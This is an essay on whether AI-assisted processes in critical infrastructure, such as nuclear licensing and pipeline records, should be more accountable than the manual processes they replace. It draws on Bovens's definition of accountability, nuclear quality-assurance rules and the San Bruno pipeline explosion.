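# Should an AI-assisted process in critical infrastructure be more accountable than the manual process it replaces?

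## What does it mean for a process to be accountable, and what does the principle demand?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisation behind electricity, transport and the other services a society depends on. The people who design, license, inspect and run it follow rules about who checks what and who signs for it, and AI systems are now taking over parts of their work. Nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States received an offer in 2026 to bring AI into their operations, and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One principle for governing this change is that the new process should be more accountable than the old one. This means that when AI takes over part of a task, it should be easier than before to find out what happened, why, and who is responsible. A weaker version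 requires only that the new process be no less accountable than the old one.

An engineer at a hypothetical plant has to confirm a document's entry for the highest pressure at which operators may run a coolant tank in normal service. In the manual process, she opens the calculation behind the entry, checks that she has the current revision, and finds that the normal operating range ends at 9 bar. The same page also has a figure of 12 bar, which is the safety limit that the tank must never exceed. She notes the difference and initials the entry. A second engineer repeats the check and countersigns, and the papers go into the plant's files.

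With AI drafting, a language model searches the same documents and writes the entry, including its citation. The engineer reads the entry, opens the citation and approves. Suppose the model gives the operating limit as 12 bar, which is actually the tank's safety limit. The citation leads to the right page and the number is on it, but the operators now have written permission to run the tank right up to its safety limit. This mistake is plausible. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* reports that, after a trial of an AI tool called Gordian on reactor licensing documents, a US Department of Energy spokesperson acknowledged that the tool needed refinement in distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges.

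### An account, and someone to give it to

In political speech, "accountable" is often little more than a compliment. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European government, proposes a narrower meaning that one can check for. On this definition, accountability requires an actor, who must explain and defend what they did, and a forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers. The actor may also face consequences. Some theorists leave out the consequences, but Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, separates being held to account from handing over information when it suits the actor. The consequences can be informal, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

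For the pressure entry, the forum might be the engineer's manager, a court after an accident, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors. Different forums want different information and judge by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Forums also face the problem of many hands, since an outsider can rarely work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. He describes four ways to deal with this. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with whoever is at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual on his or her own contribution. He finds the last approach the most morally adequate, but it also depends most on good records.

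AI increases the number of people who contribute to a process. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, points to the third-party datasets and software components inside a typical system, whose origins its users may not know. Sometimes it is hard to tell who contributed what only because people failed to record what they did, and better record-keeping would reduce the difficulty. In other cases, the causal chain is so convoluted that even good records wouldn't let anyone separate the contributions.

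Bovens's definition fits settled arrangements best. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, adopts most of it but prefers to treat accountability as a social practice that people build over time by demanding and getting explanations. She reasons that an actor who believes no explanation is due does not stop being accountable by refusing to give one. Her example of a mature practice is the investigation of a bridge collapse. If a beam failed, investigators can ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the contractor installed it improperly or someone let too much weight onto the bridge. For each question, there is an established norm and a party who should have met it. She found few such norms for the design and use of algorithms. The hand check of the tank pressure also has established norms, since everyone knows what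 a current revision is and what a second signature means, but what counts as an adequate check of a model's draft is much less settled.

Johnson thinks the AI system itself cannot be the actor, since an algorithm can neither hold obligations nor respond to interrogation. Lechterman reports a contrary view from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, who hold that AI cannot be responsible for wrongdoing but can be accountable for it, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting a model may well be a sensible remedy, but it does not give the forum a justification, which is most of what accountability consists of on Bovens's definition. The manual process therefore has to be compared with the whole AI-assisted process, meaning the people, the AI system, the records and the checks together, and people have to answer for that process.

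### Responsibility, liability, transparency, traceability

*Responsibility* is the connection between a person and an outcome that makes praise or blame appropriate. Some philosophers treat it as a precondition of accountability. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work on computing Lechterman discusses, does not. She holds that people can owe an account of what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did without being to blame for it. Her usage suits the plant better, because the engineer who approved "12 bar" owes an explanation even if nobody could reasonably have caught the error.

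*Liability* is about who must by law pay for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against the common habit of running it together with responsibility, and it comes apart from accountability too. An insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining anything. The reverse also happens. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) return to four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified in 1996, and one of them is ownership without liability, where a firm owns software but escapes the cost of its failures. (The others are many hands, the treatment of bugs as inevitable, and the computer as scapegoat.)

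*Transparency* means that information is open to view. Bovens regards it as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will look at it.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow a result back to its sources, the steps taken and the people who approved it. It is the term closest to what AI vendors offer, and public bodies ask for it too. *From Principles to Practice* (2024) reports that the EU's AI Act requires extensive documentation of high-risk systems, and that the US Government Accountability Office advises organisations to document the results of their monitoring and any corrective action. But the tank entry was traceable and still wrong. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint about software releases, usefully distinguishes provenance (where a thing came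 from), traceability (how things relate to one another) and justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step someone took). Of the three, only justifiability gives grounds for rejecting a step. The link from the tank entry to its source page establishes provenance and traceability, but refusing the entry requires a further judgement about what kind of number 12 bar is.

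### Five components

Bovens's definition is rather abstract for comparing two ways of doing the same task, so the breakdown below turns it into five components to look for. This working scheme does not come from Bovens or any regulator, though the first four components follow his definition fairly closely. The fifth, correction, goes a little beyond it, towards what he calls the learning perspective on accountability.

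| Component | What has to exist | Tank entry checked by hand | Tank entry drafted with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Evidence from the time of the work of what people and software did | The calculation, its revision number, two dated signatures | The same, plus the instruction to the model, the model version, the passages it retrieved and the engineer's edits |
| Reasons | The grounds for this result over the alternatives | A note that 9 bar ends the operating range and 12 bar is the safety limit | An equivalent note from a person, or a generated explanation that a person has checked against the source |
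| Named responsible person | Someone identifiable who must answer for the result | The engineer who signed | An engineer with the time, competence and authority to reject the draft |
| Outside scrutiny | A forum beyond the team that can get at the record and question the person | An NRC reviewer asks for the calculation and interviews the engineer | The reviewer can also get the AI records, and can question someone who understands the tool |
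| Correction | A way to put the error right and find its other effects | A revised entry and a search for documents that copied the number | The same, plus a search through other drafts from the same tool |

A language model will readily produce a fluent paragraph on why it chose 12 bar, but unless somebody has compared that paragraph with the source, it is more output to check and doesn't belong in the row on reasons. In the last row, AI changes the scale of the problem. A tired engineer who confuses two numbers has probably done so once, while a tool that confuses limits with ranges may have done it in every document it drafted that month. Correcting the tool's errors to the same standard therefore takes more work, though a good log would make them quicker to find.

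### Parity, and more than parity

The baseline is the manual process, meaning the existing way of doing the task before anyone adds AI, including its ordinary software, records, checks and signatures. There are two possible demands relative to this baseline. These are also working definitions, with no official standing.

1. The *parity standard*: the AI-assisted process must be no worse than the manual process on any of the five components.
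2. The *higher standard*: the parity standard, plus a real improvement on at least one component.

Let m₁ to m₅ stand for how well the manual process does on the five components, and a₁ to a₅ for how well the AI-assisted process does. Parity requires aᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i. The higher standard adds aⱼ > mⱼ for at least one j, which gives it the same form as a Pareto improvement, where somebody gains and nobody loses. The comparison needs only a judgement of better, worse or equal for each component, not numerical scores. I take a "real" improvement to be one that a forum could use, which is a stricter test than being measurable. A log that lets an inspector find every copy of the 12-bar error in an afternoon would qualify, but ten thousand extra pages in an archive that nobody can search would not.

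The obvious alternative is a weighted total, which multiplies each component's score by its importance and adds the results. Suppose the manual process scores 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2 out of 4, in the order of the table, and the AI-assisted process scores 4, 2, 0, 3 and 3. With equal weights, the AI-assisted process wins by 12 to 11, despite scoring zero for having a named responsible person. An inspector would find an excellent log but nobody to question. On Bovens's definition, there would be no accountability relationship, because the first thing it requires is an actor. Giving that component more weight would reverse this result, but under any fixed weights short of a veto, a large enough gain on other components could still outweigh the missing person if the scale allowed it.

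The parity standard rules out all such trades, so it would exclude a process that makes outside scrutiny far easier but written reasons slightly worse. Someone who cares about accountability overall might reasonably accept that trade. The best reply is that the organisation introducing the AI usually controls the rest of the workflow, so it can restore whatever the change removed, for instance by keeping the engineer's handwritten note. This reply is weaker where restoring the lost component would cost more than the AI saves, and in those cases the parity standard rules the change out.

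Neither standard measures accuracy. An AI-assisted process could make fewer mistakes than engineers do and still fail parity because nobody can reconstruct the mistakes it does make. Accountability also cannot determine the right pressure for the tank. Lechterman describes accountability's main function as verifying compliance with standards that people have settled on other grounds.

### Which infrastructure, and which uses of AI

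Legal lists of critical infrastructure differ between countries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains that such lists exist because these systems support vital functions of society, including safety, health and economic stability. Its cases are power grids, railways and air traffic. Nuclear plants qualify for the same reason, and their record-keeping requirements are unusually demanding.

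The job the AI does matters more for accountability. Some systems draft or check documents. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that in the Department of Energy's trial, a team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. The department estimated that this would take a team of people four to six weeks. Other systems advise operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It sets out evidence for and against several possible actions, so the operator isn't limited to accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. AI can also act on equipment, such as by rerouting a train or opening a valve, without waiting for approval.

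Lechterman describes human involvement in common terms that partly match these uses. A human is "in the loop" when AI advises and the human decides, "on the loop" when AI acts and the human watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when no human is actively involved. Drafting counts as in the loop, but the time available for review varies within that category. A reviewer may have weeks to examine a drafted licence application, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed for years. A grid operator may have only minutes to decide, and must often reconstruct the reasons afterwards. When AI acts directly, the named person is answerable mainly for the decision to switch it on and for the limits placed on it.

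One plant can use AI in all three ways, so a single verdict on "AI at the plant" would mean little. *Keeping critical national infrastructure safe*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, recommends breaking systems down as far as practical and assessing the level of automation for each part. The comparison with the manual process also has to be made task by task.

### Who holds the principle

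No source quoted here states the higher standard in full. The closest is *The New Nuclear Delivery Model*, by Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy with an interest in the business. The document, which is more about building nuclear plants than licensing them, argues that an independent forecast held by the owner creates a record of each warning, who received it and who decided what, and that this record makes accountability "enforceable rather than nominal". This is an argument for improving on manual practice. The document also firmly states that AI does not settle who is accountable, and that a traceability tool is only as trustworthy as the reporting line it sits on. A hurried contractor and an independent quality department could get very different results from the same software.

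Vendors promise more on the record but less on the other parts of accountability. In *Working smarter in nuclear*, an interview with people from the software firm Nuclearn, Jerrold Vincent says that everything its AI produces can be traced to a citation and a document revision. Even if that is always true, it covers only the record, and the 12-bar entry would still pass that test. In the American Nuclear Society's article, a spokesperson for the Department of Energy, which is promoting the technology, says that Gordian brings out missing or inconsistent information that might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. If independent testing confirmed this, it would be an improvement in correction. An industry contributor to World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* on AI search of safety documents answers the worry that AI can make mistakes with "Yes, but so can we". That is a fair point about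 error rates, but it doesn't make the process any more accountable.

People with less to sell tend to ask that an AI-assisted process be as accountable as the manual one, rather than more so. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, wants inspectors to spend less time on administration without compromising the quality or independence of the agency's decisions or public trust. She is speaking of the regulator's own use of AI, and her list is not the five components, but she is asking that AI make things no worse. BCS's *Responsible AI and automation* likewise asks whether organisations are equipped to *remain* accountable for what their systems produce.

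Critics of AI in licensing start from similar premises but reach different conclusions. The Substack essay *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* accepts that the controls on Gordian may be adequate for now, but objects that they are undeclared and that no outside party oversees them, so nobody would notice if a later system had weaker ones. It proposes formal accounting for AI, modeled on nuclear material accountancy, which would add outside scrutiny of the tool itself. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that licensing obliges operators to demonstrate control of their risks and take responsibility for them, and concludes that generative AI should be kept out of the process altogether.

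Existing law does not clearly require an AI-assisted process to be even as accountable as the manual process it replaces. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the research institute SwRI reviewed US nuclear regulations for possible conflicts with AI and found that most requirements specify that an action be completed, without specifying a human's role in it. A plant could meet the wording of such a requirement even after the engineer who used to do the checking had gone.

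## How accountable are the manual processes that AI would replace?

The parity standard is only as demanding as the manual process it refers to. It is hard to meet if engineers keep good records and can explain their decisions, and easy if the old files are a mess. Two American cases suggest the range. The nuclear industry has unusually strict rules on checking and recording work, and one can follow a calculation through them step by step. In gas transmission, an explosion in 2010 allowed investigators to compare an operator's records with the pipe it had actually buried. The cases aren't directly comparable, because the nuclear rules show what ought to happen, while the explosion shows what did happen at one company, in a case that came to light because it went so badly.

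### From author to archive

The central nuclear rule is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1970. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces the text, including the March 2026 amendments. The rule's eighteen criteria cover quality assurance for work that affects a plant's safety-related functions, from design and purchasing to repair, with stricter control for items that matter more to safety.

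Suppose the coolant tank is safety-related and an engineer has to calculate the top of its normal operating range. She starts from the design basis, the set of functions and limits that the design must respect, and follows a written procedure, as Criterion V requires. She arrives at 9 bar. Criterion III, on design control, requires the plant to have measures for translating the design basis correctly into specifications, drawings, procedures and instructions. The 12-bar entry would be a failure of this translation, because a correct number was put in the wrong place.

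Someone other than the author must then verify the calculation, but this checker can work for the same organisation. Criterion III gives a design review, a second calculation by an alternative or simplified method, and a suitable test programme as examples of acceptable methods. Some checks prove more than others. A colleague who reads through the calculation may adopt the author's assumptions without noticing, whereas one who reaches 9 bar by a different method has tested the result. Either check can be recorded with just the checker's initials on a form, which don't show which method was used.

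Next, someone with the authority to release documents reviews the calculation for adequacy and approves it. Criterion VI also requires the plant to send the document to where people do the work and make sure they use it there. If someone later wants to change 9 bar to 8.5, the organisation that reviewed and approved the original must also review and approve the change, unless the applicant designates another. That tends to keep the decision with people who know why the number was 9.

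The calculation then goes into the plant's records. Criterion XVII requires these records to provide sufficient evidence of the work and to be identifiable and retrievable. They include the results of reviews, tests and audits, along with related data such as staff qualifications. Inspection and test records must identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable, and any action taken on a deficiency. The plant must also decide how long to keep its records, where to keep them, and who is responsible for them.

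That list does not include reasons. A careful author will record why she chose one method over another, and her company's procedures may require it, but Appendix B does not expressly require a record of the alternatives she rejected.

Other criteria support this chain. Criterion I lets the company delegate quality assurance work to contractors, but the company remains responsible for the programme, and the people who do the work must have enough independence from cost and schedule. Criterion XVIII requires periodic audits by trained people with no direct responsibility for the area they audit. Criterion XVI requires the company to determine the cause of any significant problem found, act to prevent a repeat, and report both to management.

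A separate regulation, NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9), requires that information an applicant or licensee provides to the agency, or must keep under its rules, be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The duty falls on the company, so the regulator can hold it to account even when the files don't show which engineer made a mistake. The duty applies however the information was produced, so an AI-drafted licence document must meet the same standard. The company must also notify the agency of information that it has identified as significant for public health and safety. An error that nobody has noticed doesn't trigger this second duty, although it may still breach the duty to be accurate.

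This baseline may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent technical advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a plant could use Appendix T only if it repeats an earlier design without changing the safety equipment. The committee considers Appendix T an adequate alternative and likes its added software requirements, but notes that it may remove the need for the NRC to oversee suppliers and vendors. If the final rule does that, an AI-assisted process that gets less outside scrutiny than the manual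 process of 2026 could still get as much as the manual process of 2027.

### The pipe under San Bruno

On the evening of 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) gas transmission line burst in a residential area of San Bruno, California, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died and 38 homes burned down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire*, in 2011. The report describes a crater about 72 feet long and a broken section of pipe that weighed about 3,000 pounds.

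PG&E's drawings showed Line 132 at that point as seamless 30-inch steel pipe of a known grade, with a wall 0.375 inches thick. Investigators found pipe with welded seams running along its length. The ruptured segment consisted of five sections, some only about four feet long, with several different types of seam weld. *NTSB Finding of Inaccurate PG&E Recordkeeping* (2011), from the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), quotes the NTSB's warning that these short pieces "of unknown specifications" might be weaker than the pipe in the records. It also quotes NTSB chairwoman Deborah Hersman as saying that "even a layperson could see the patchwork of welds".

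PG&E had installed the segment in 1956, when it relocated part of the line. The Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* reports that the seams were welded only on the outside, a defect that officials said a visual inspection could easily have found. PG&E's records named a manufacturer, but investigators could not confirm that this firm had made all the pieces. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Origin of faulty pipe still unknown* (2011) reports that almost a year after the explosion, the company still had no records showing where the pipe came from. Hersman called this "one of the biggest difficulties for our investigators".

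An operator needs to know what a pipe consists of to decide how much pressure it can take and which defects to look for. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E's president, notes that the geographic database the company used to manage pipeline safety was not complete and accurate, and that PG&E did not require it to be. The company had also chosen an assessment method for Line 132 that could not detect seam defects.

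The NTSB judged that the probable cause of the explosion was poor quality control in 1956, together with a safety programme that failed to find the defective pipe and repair or remove it, so record-keeping alone was not to blame. A correct entry would have given engineers a reason to test the seams, but that might not have been enough. The same letter criticises PG&E for ignoring known seam cracks elsewhere on Line 132.

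### Traceable, verifiable and complete

The NTSB acted on the records before finishing its investigation. On 3 January 2011 it told PG&E to search for every drawing, specification and test record for its lines in populated areas, and said these records should be "traceable, verifiable, and complete". If PG&E couldn't find them, it was to test the lines with pressurized water. A week later the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), reminded operators nationwide of much the same standard. A January 2012 federal law directed PHMSA to require gas operators to verify the records behind their maximum pressures in populated and other high-consequence areas.

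PHMSA defined the three words in a bulletin that appeared in the Federal Register (2012) that May.

| Word | What PHMSA means | A record that could qualify | A record that would raise doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | One can clearly link the record to original information about the pipeline segment or facility | Pipe mill records, a purchase requisition, or drawings of the line as built | A transcription that nobody has compared with other documents |
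| Verifiable | Separate documentation confirms the information | The contract specification for a pressure test, plus the pressure charts or field logs | An affidavit that someone signed years after the test |
| Complete | A signature, date or other marking shows that someone finalised the record | A test record that gives the segment, the tester, the duration, the test medium, the temperatures and the pressures | Notes of a test that failed and restarted, with no clear sign that the pipe passed |

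"Traceable" here means less than being able to follow a result back through its steps and approvals. A record is traceable if it can be linked to original information, even if that information is wrong. PHMSA lists as-built drawings as examples of traceable records, and PG&E's drawings were of that type. The requirement for separate confirmation might have exposed the error, because a purchase order or a metallurgical test of the pipe would have had to agree with the drawing. None of the three words covers reasons, so a record could satisfy all of them without anyone being able to learn why the company had used those short pieces of pipe.

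When the records fall short, PHMSA advises operators to examine the pipe itself. They can dig it up, measure its strength or test it under pressure, and they should take a more conservative approach if the facts remain unknowable. This works for physical equipment but would not work for a licensing judgement, because nobody can recover the reasoning behind a decision if the people who made it left no account.

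The rules had also let many operators run older pipelines, such as those of the 1950s, with very few records. Operators could set a line's maximum pressure at the highest pressure at which it had run during the five years before regulation began. Older lines could use that figure without a pressure test and without meeting the later record-keeping requirements. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PHMSA says that the exemption from testing was added at the final stage of the rulemaking, and that the original notice gave the public no chance to comment on it.

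It is harder to say how operators have fared since then. According to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2012), the law required operators to verify their records by 3 July 2012, less than two months after PHMSA's bulletin, and to submit documentation on lines with insufficient information by July 2013. PHMSA also planned to collect figures from 2013 on the mileage with and without verifiable records, which would be the proper measure of the whole industry.

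The early evidence concerns PG&E and is poor. IBEW 1245's *Feds question transmission safety* (2011), a press report on the website of an electrical workers' union, shows that in September 2011 the NTSB still considered much of the data in the company's database on the San Bruno line to be "assumed, unknown or erroneous". By then PG&E had apparently begun to check the records for more than 1,800 miles of pipe. Eight months was a short time for a search of that size, and these difficulties don't show how other operators did, or how PG&E did later.

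### How manual work does on the five components

How good a record is depends heavily on whether anyone outside the team has a right to see it. Nuclear plants must be able to retrieve their calculations, and auditors check whether they can. PG&E went 54 years without discovering that its drawings of one pipeline segment were wrong. Copying can also introduce errors into manual records. People move information from drawings to ledgers and from ledgers to databases, and at each transfer a guess can be recorded as fact. PHMSA's warning about transcribed documents concerns this ordinary clerical work, which long predates AI.

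Manual processes record *reasons* poorly, but the people who did the work can often explain them. The engineer who worked out the 9 bar figure had to learn how the tank behaves, so an NRC reviewer can ask her questions that no form covers, such as whether the figure would hold if the coolant ran hotter than she had assumed. She may know the answer, or know which part of the calculation to repeat. This knowledge, a by-product of doing the calculation, is probably the greatest strength of the manual process and the easiest to lose when a tool produces the number for her. But she will retire long before the plant closes, and people are less reliable about their own reasons than they suppose.

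Even where a form has a space for reasons, people may leave it blank. The pressure rise that burst Line 132 began with electrical work at PG&E's Milpitas Terminal, which needed clearance from the company's gas control centre. According to the NTSB, the clearance form indicated that the terminal would not function normally during the work. The form called for an explanation, but nobody had given one, and the "Sequence of Operations" section was blank. The control centre approved the form anyway. PG&E's staff knew how to do better, because the form for a planned pressure increase in 2008 had set out the steps in detail.

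This approval also shows how little a signature can prove about the *named responsible person*. About an hour after the rupture, a control-room operator said of the electrical work that "it wasn't supposed to affect anything", the opposite of what the form indicated. An approval identifies whom a forum should question, but it is weak evidence that the person read the document and weaker evidence that they understood it. PHMSA is similarly cautious about affidavits. It generally accepts them only as support for other documents, and only if someone with reason to know about the test signed them at the time. A name is still useful. If investigators had known who accepted the pipe in 1956, they could at least have looked for that person's other jobs.

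*Outside scrutiny* failed at San Bruno even though a regulator had raised the right issue. In 2005 the California commission found in an audit that PG&E had not considered whether to fit valves that close automatically or by remote control. PG&E replied in 2006 with a memorandum that, according to the NTSB, did not directly discuss any of the factors listed in the regulations and concluded that such valves would have "little or no effect" on safety. When the line burst, PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, with mechanics driving out to close valves by hand. A PG&E manager later acknowledged that remote valves could have saved about an hour.

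The commission had the power to question PG&E, and PG&E gave it an account, so most of Bovens's requirements for accountability were met. But the account was inadequate, and the commission did not press hard enough for a better one. The NTSB listed the commission's failure to detect the weaknesses in PG&E's safety programme among the contributing causes, and the commission opened its formal investigation of the company's records based on the NTSB's findings, not its own.

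A forum also needs enough expertise to use the information it receives. Antrobus and Van Gelderen complain in *Revolutionising nuclear safety documentation* that nuclear documents can take more than a year to approve, and that links between a plant's systems are hard to find in them "unless you're an expert". They work for a consultancy that promotes AI as a solution, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem. The problem is believable, though, and it means a plant could meet the requirement for retrievable records while an inspector who didn't already know what to ask for got little use out of them.

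On paper, Appendix B sets a high standard for *correction*, requiring a company to find the cause of a significant problem and prevent a repeat. PG&E's own reviews of its pipeline safety programme were, in the NTSB's words, "superficial and resulted in no improvements". Its reviews of how well it informed the public had a similar fault. They recorded that the company had sent the required mailings. A contractor sent survey cards to 15,302 addresses near the pipelines and got 20 back, and most of those who answered could not recall seeing any recent safety information. PG&E changed nothing in response. Even when a company tries to fix an error, manual correction is slow, because someone has to work out which other documents relied on the wrong figure and open them one at a time.

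This is a problem for the parity standard. An operator whose files resemble PG&E's in 2010 could introduce AI, keep equally bad records, and meet the standard. The operator would still be bound by PHMSA's rules or Appendix B, but parity would add very little to them, and it is strictest for organisations that were already careful.

### Power lines and field notes

The most direct claim that AI improves on manual records comes from power-line inspection. In a commentary for POWER, Kaitlyn Albertoli argues that utilities have traditionally relied on field crews, paper records and scattered collections of images. She says that after a wildfire, even a utility that had inspected its lines thoroughly could find it extremely hard to prove what it knew and when. She says AI inspection systems analyse images from drones and other cameras, flag damaged or overheating equipment, and keep searchable,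 time-stamped records of what the software found, how people validated it and when crews made the repair.

Albertoli is the chief executive of Buzz Solutions and has a commercial interest in the claim. She gives no measurements, such as how often investigators could reconstruct an inspection from field notes compared with an AI system's files. The claim is still plausible. She says that after a fire, investigators want to know, among other things, when someone last inspected the equipment, how severe the problem was and how quickly the utility acted. They can answer these questions better from a database of dated records than from a box of notebooks.

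Much of the improvement, though, comes from the drone, the clock and the database. A utility could get many of the same records without AI by giving its human inspectors tablets that photograph each pole, record the time and link the photograph to the repair order. AI adds the capacity to go through millions of images that, on Albertoli's account, people can no longer review consistently by hand. But a field inspector who notes that a pole is sound has stood in front of it and can say what she looked at, whereas a time-stamped image with no flag shows only that the software raised no alarm. Unless the utility has people check a sample of those images, possibly nobody has looked at the pole.

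## Why should automation raise the standard instead of only matching it?

Matching the manual process is a low standard for an operator whose files are as bad as PG&E's were, and most people would want more. But PG&E should have kept better records in 1956 too, long before language models, so an argument for a higher standard has to explain why using AI should raise it. There are four possible reasons. People can run experiments on software that they can't run on each other, and what software does is easy to record. Automation may also leave nobody who can properly answer for the work, and a system repeats its mistakes wherever people use it.

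### Running the decision again

The computer scientist Ed Felten argues that making a process algorithmic improves our ability to understand its results (*Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy blog). His example is a process for awarding some benefit that must not discriminate against a disadvantaged group. A person who makes the awards can lie about her reasons, or sincerely but wrongly believe she was fair. With an algorithm, someone can check whether it received the applicants' group status, change that one field and run it again, or collect statistics on how its parts affect the group.

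This argument for the higher standard has three premises. A forum needs to find out why a process produced the result it did, people can't reliably report their own reasons, and anyone with access to software can experiment on it. If all three hold, an AI-assisted process can be investigated in a way the manual process never could, and the operator ought to make that possible.

After the 12-bar error, an investigator could give the model the same page with the two figures in reverse order, then with "safety limit" in a heading instead of a footnote, and see which change makes it answer 9 bar. The investigator couldn't do this with the engineer, who would remember the page and know it was a test.

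Felten's example works for a program with few inputs, but a language model takes in whole documents. One reader commented under the post that a machine-learned classifier might lower Group G's chances by only 1% or so, and might infer membership from a combination of other facts, so there would be no single field to change. Re-running can still detect effects this small, but it takes many runs. Suppose a drafting tool confuses limits with ranges in 1% of entries under one page layout and 2% under another. An investigator would need to test about 2,300 entries in each layout for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A model might get through that many entries overnight, which is far more than anyone could ask of engineers.

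However, the inspector would need access to the same version of the model that made the mistake. Felten thinks the real problem behind complaints about opaque algorithms is usually that someone is keeping the algorithm or its data secret. The company may have good legal or commercial reasons for doing so, but using a computer doesn't force it to keep them secret. Felten is right about who is to blame, but that doesn't help an inspector who is denied access. Another reader, John Millington, argued that your use of an algorithm is only as accountable to me as you are. Re-running the model is therefore useful mainly to a forum that can compel the operator to allow it.

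Re-running also reveals little about why someone chose the software. A third reader recalled that his aunt, a biology professor, brought him her class's scores and asked what weights would give certain students the grades she had already picked. Her formula would have produced the same grades every time, and no experiment on it would have exposed her. A plant could likewise pick a drafting tool because its drafts prompt fewer awkward questions. Inspectability therefore shows that an AI-assisted process can be more accountable in some respects, but it doesn't yet show that anyone has to make it so.

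### What costs little

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue for a duty of this kind. They start from a premise they share with their opponents, that people should make consequential decisions as transparent as feasible, at least where the burden is small. They add that engineers can often specify how an algorithm works more clearly than anyone can specify how a brain does, which gives a default reason to make algorithms more transparent than people. Designers can also change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can change a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that more control brings more responsibility for the results.

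Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft's stabilising software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. One could explain this as if the software were a person who believed that the aircraft was going up and decided to correct for it. That explanation is true but incomplete, because it leaves out the design choice that made the aircraft vulnerable, which engineers would need to know about to prevent another crash.

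Their argument is about transparency, and it extends to some components of accountability more easily than others. A computer can log the passages a model retrieved at almost no extra cost, but someone has to pay the salaries of a competent person with time to reject the draft and an inspector who can understand the log. The duty to make cheap improvements therefore supports a better record, and perhaps quicker correction, but not every improvement a regulator might want.

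It may also prove too much. The premise about consequential decisions applies to people as well as algorithms, so it would equally tell a utility with no AI to give its field inspectors tablets. I think the best reply concerns timing. An organisation that introduces AI is already buying software, rewriting procedures and retraining staff, and adding a good log at that point costs less than reopening a settled manual process. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention a further reason in a footnote, without developing it: people have a right to privacy and machines don't. A plant that recorded everything an engineer looked at during a calculation would be spying on her, while a list of the passages a model retrieved intrudes on nobody. (The log would also hold her instructions and edits, so some of the problem remains.)

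The duty is only a default. Günther and Kasirzadeh allow that other considerations can override it, such as the risk of keeping powerful but opaque algorithms out of areas where they could lead to a breakthrough.

### Nobody left to answer

In a 1996 essay, Nissenbaum warned that in computerised societies, harm would increasingly occur without anyone answering for it, sometimes because people were honestly puzzled about who was responsible and sometimes because they were evading blame. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, raise the same concern about machine learning. When software replaces the people who were accountable for a process, accountability can disappear with them.

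Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explains how a machine can cause harm for which no one is responsible, even if everyone behaves well. We can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it. Normally, the operator is responsible if the machine behaves as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This division doesn't work for machines that learn during use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that it couldn't have predicted this, since the system had changed its own parameters after installation. Matthias also gives the example of a nuclear power plant's controlling computer, which works too fast and with too many variables for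 anyone to supervise in real time.

He concludes that morality and law must somehow address the gap. This supports a higher standard only if an organisation that removes someone who could have answered to the forum owes the forum something in return, a premise that neither he nor Nissenbaum states. The organisation might keep a fuller record, give inspectors easier access or correct mistakes faster.

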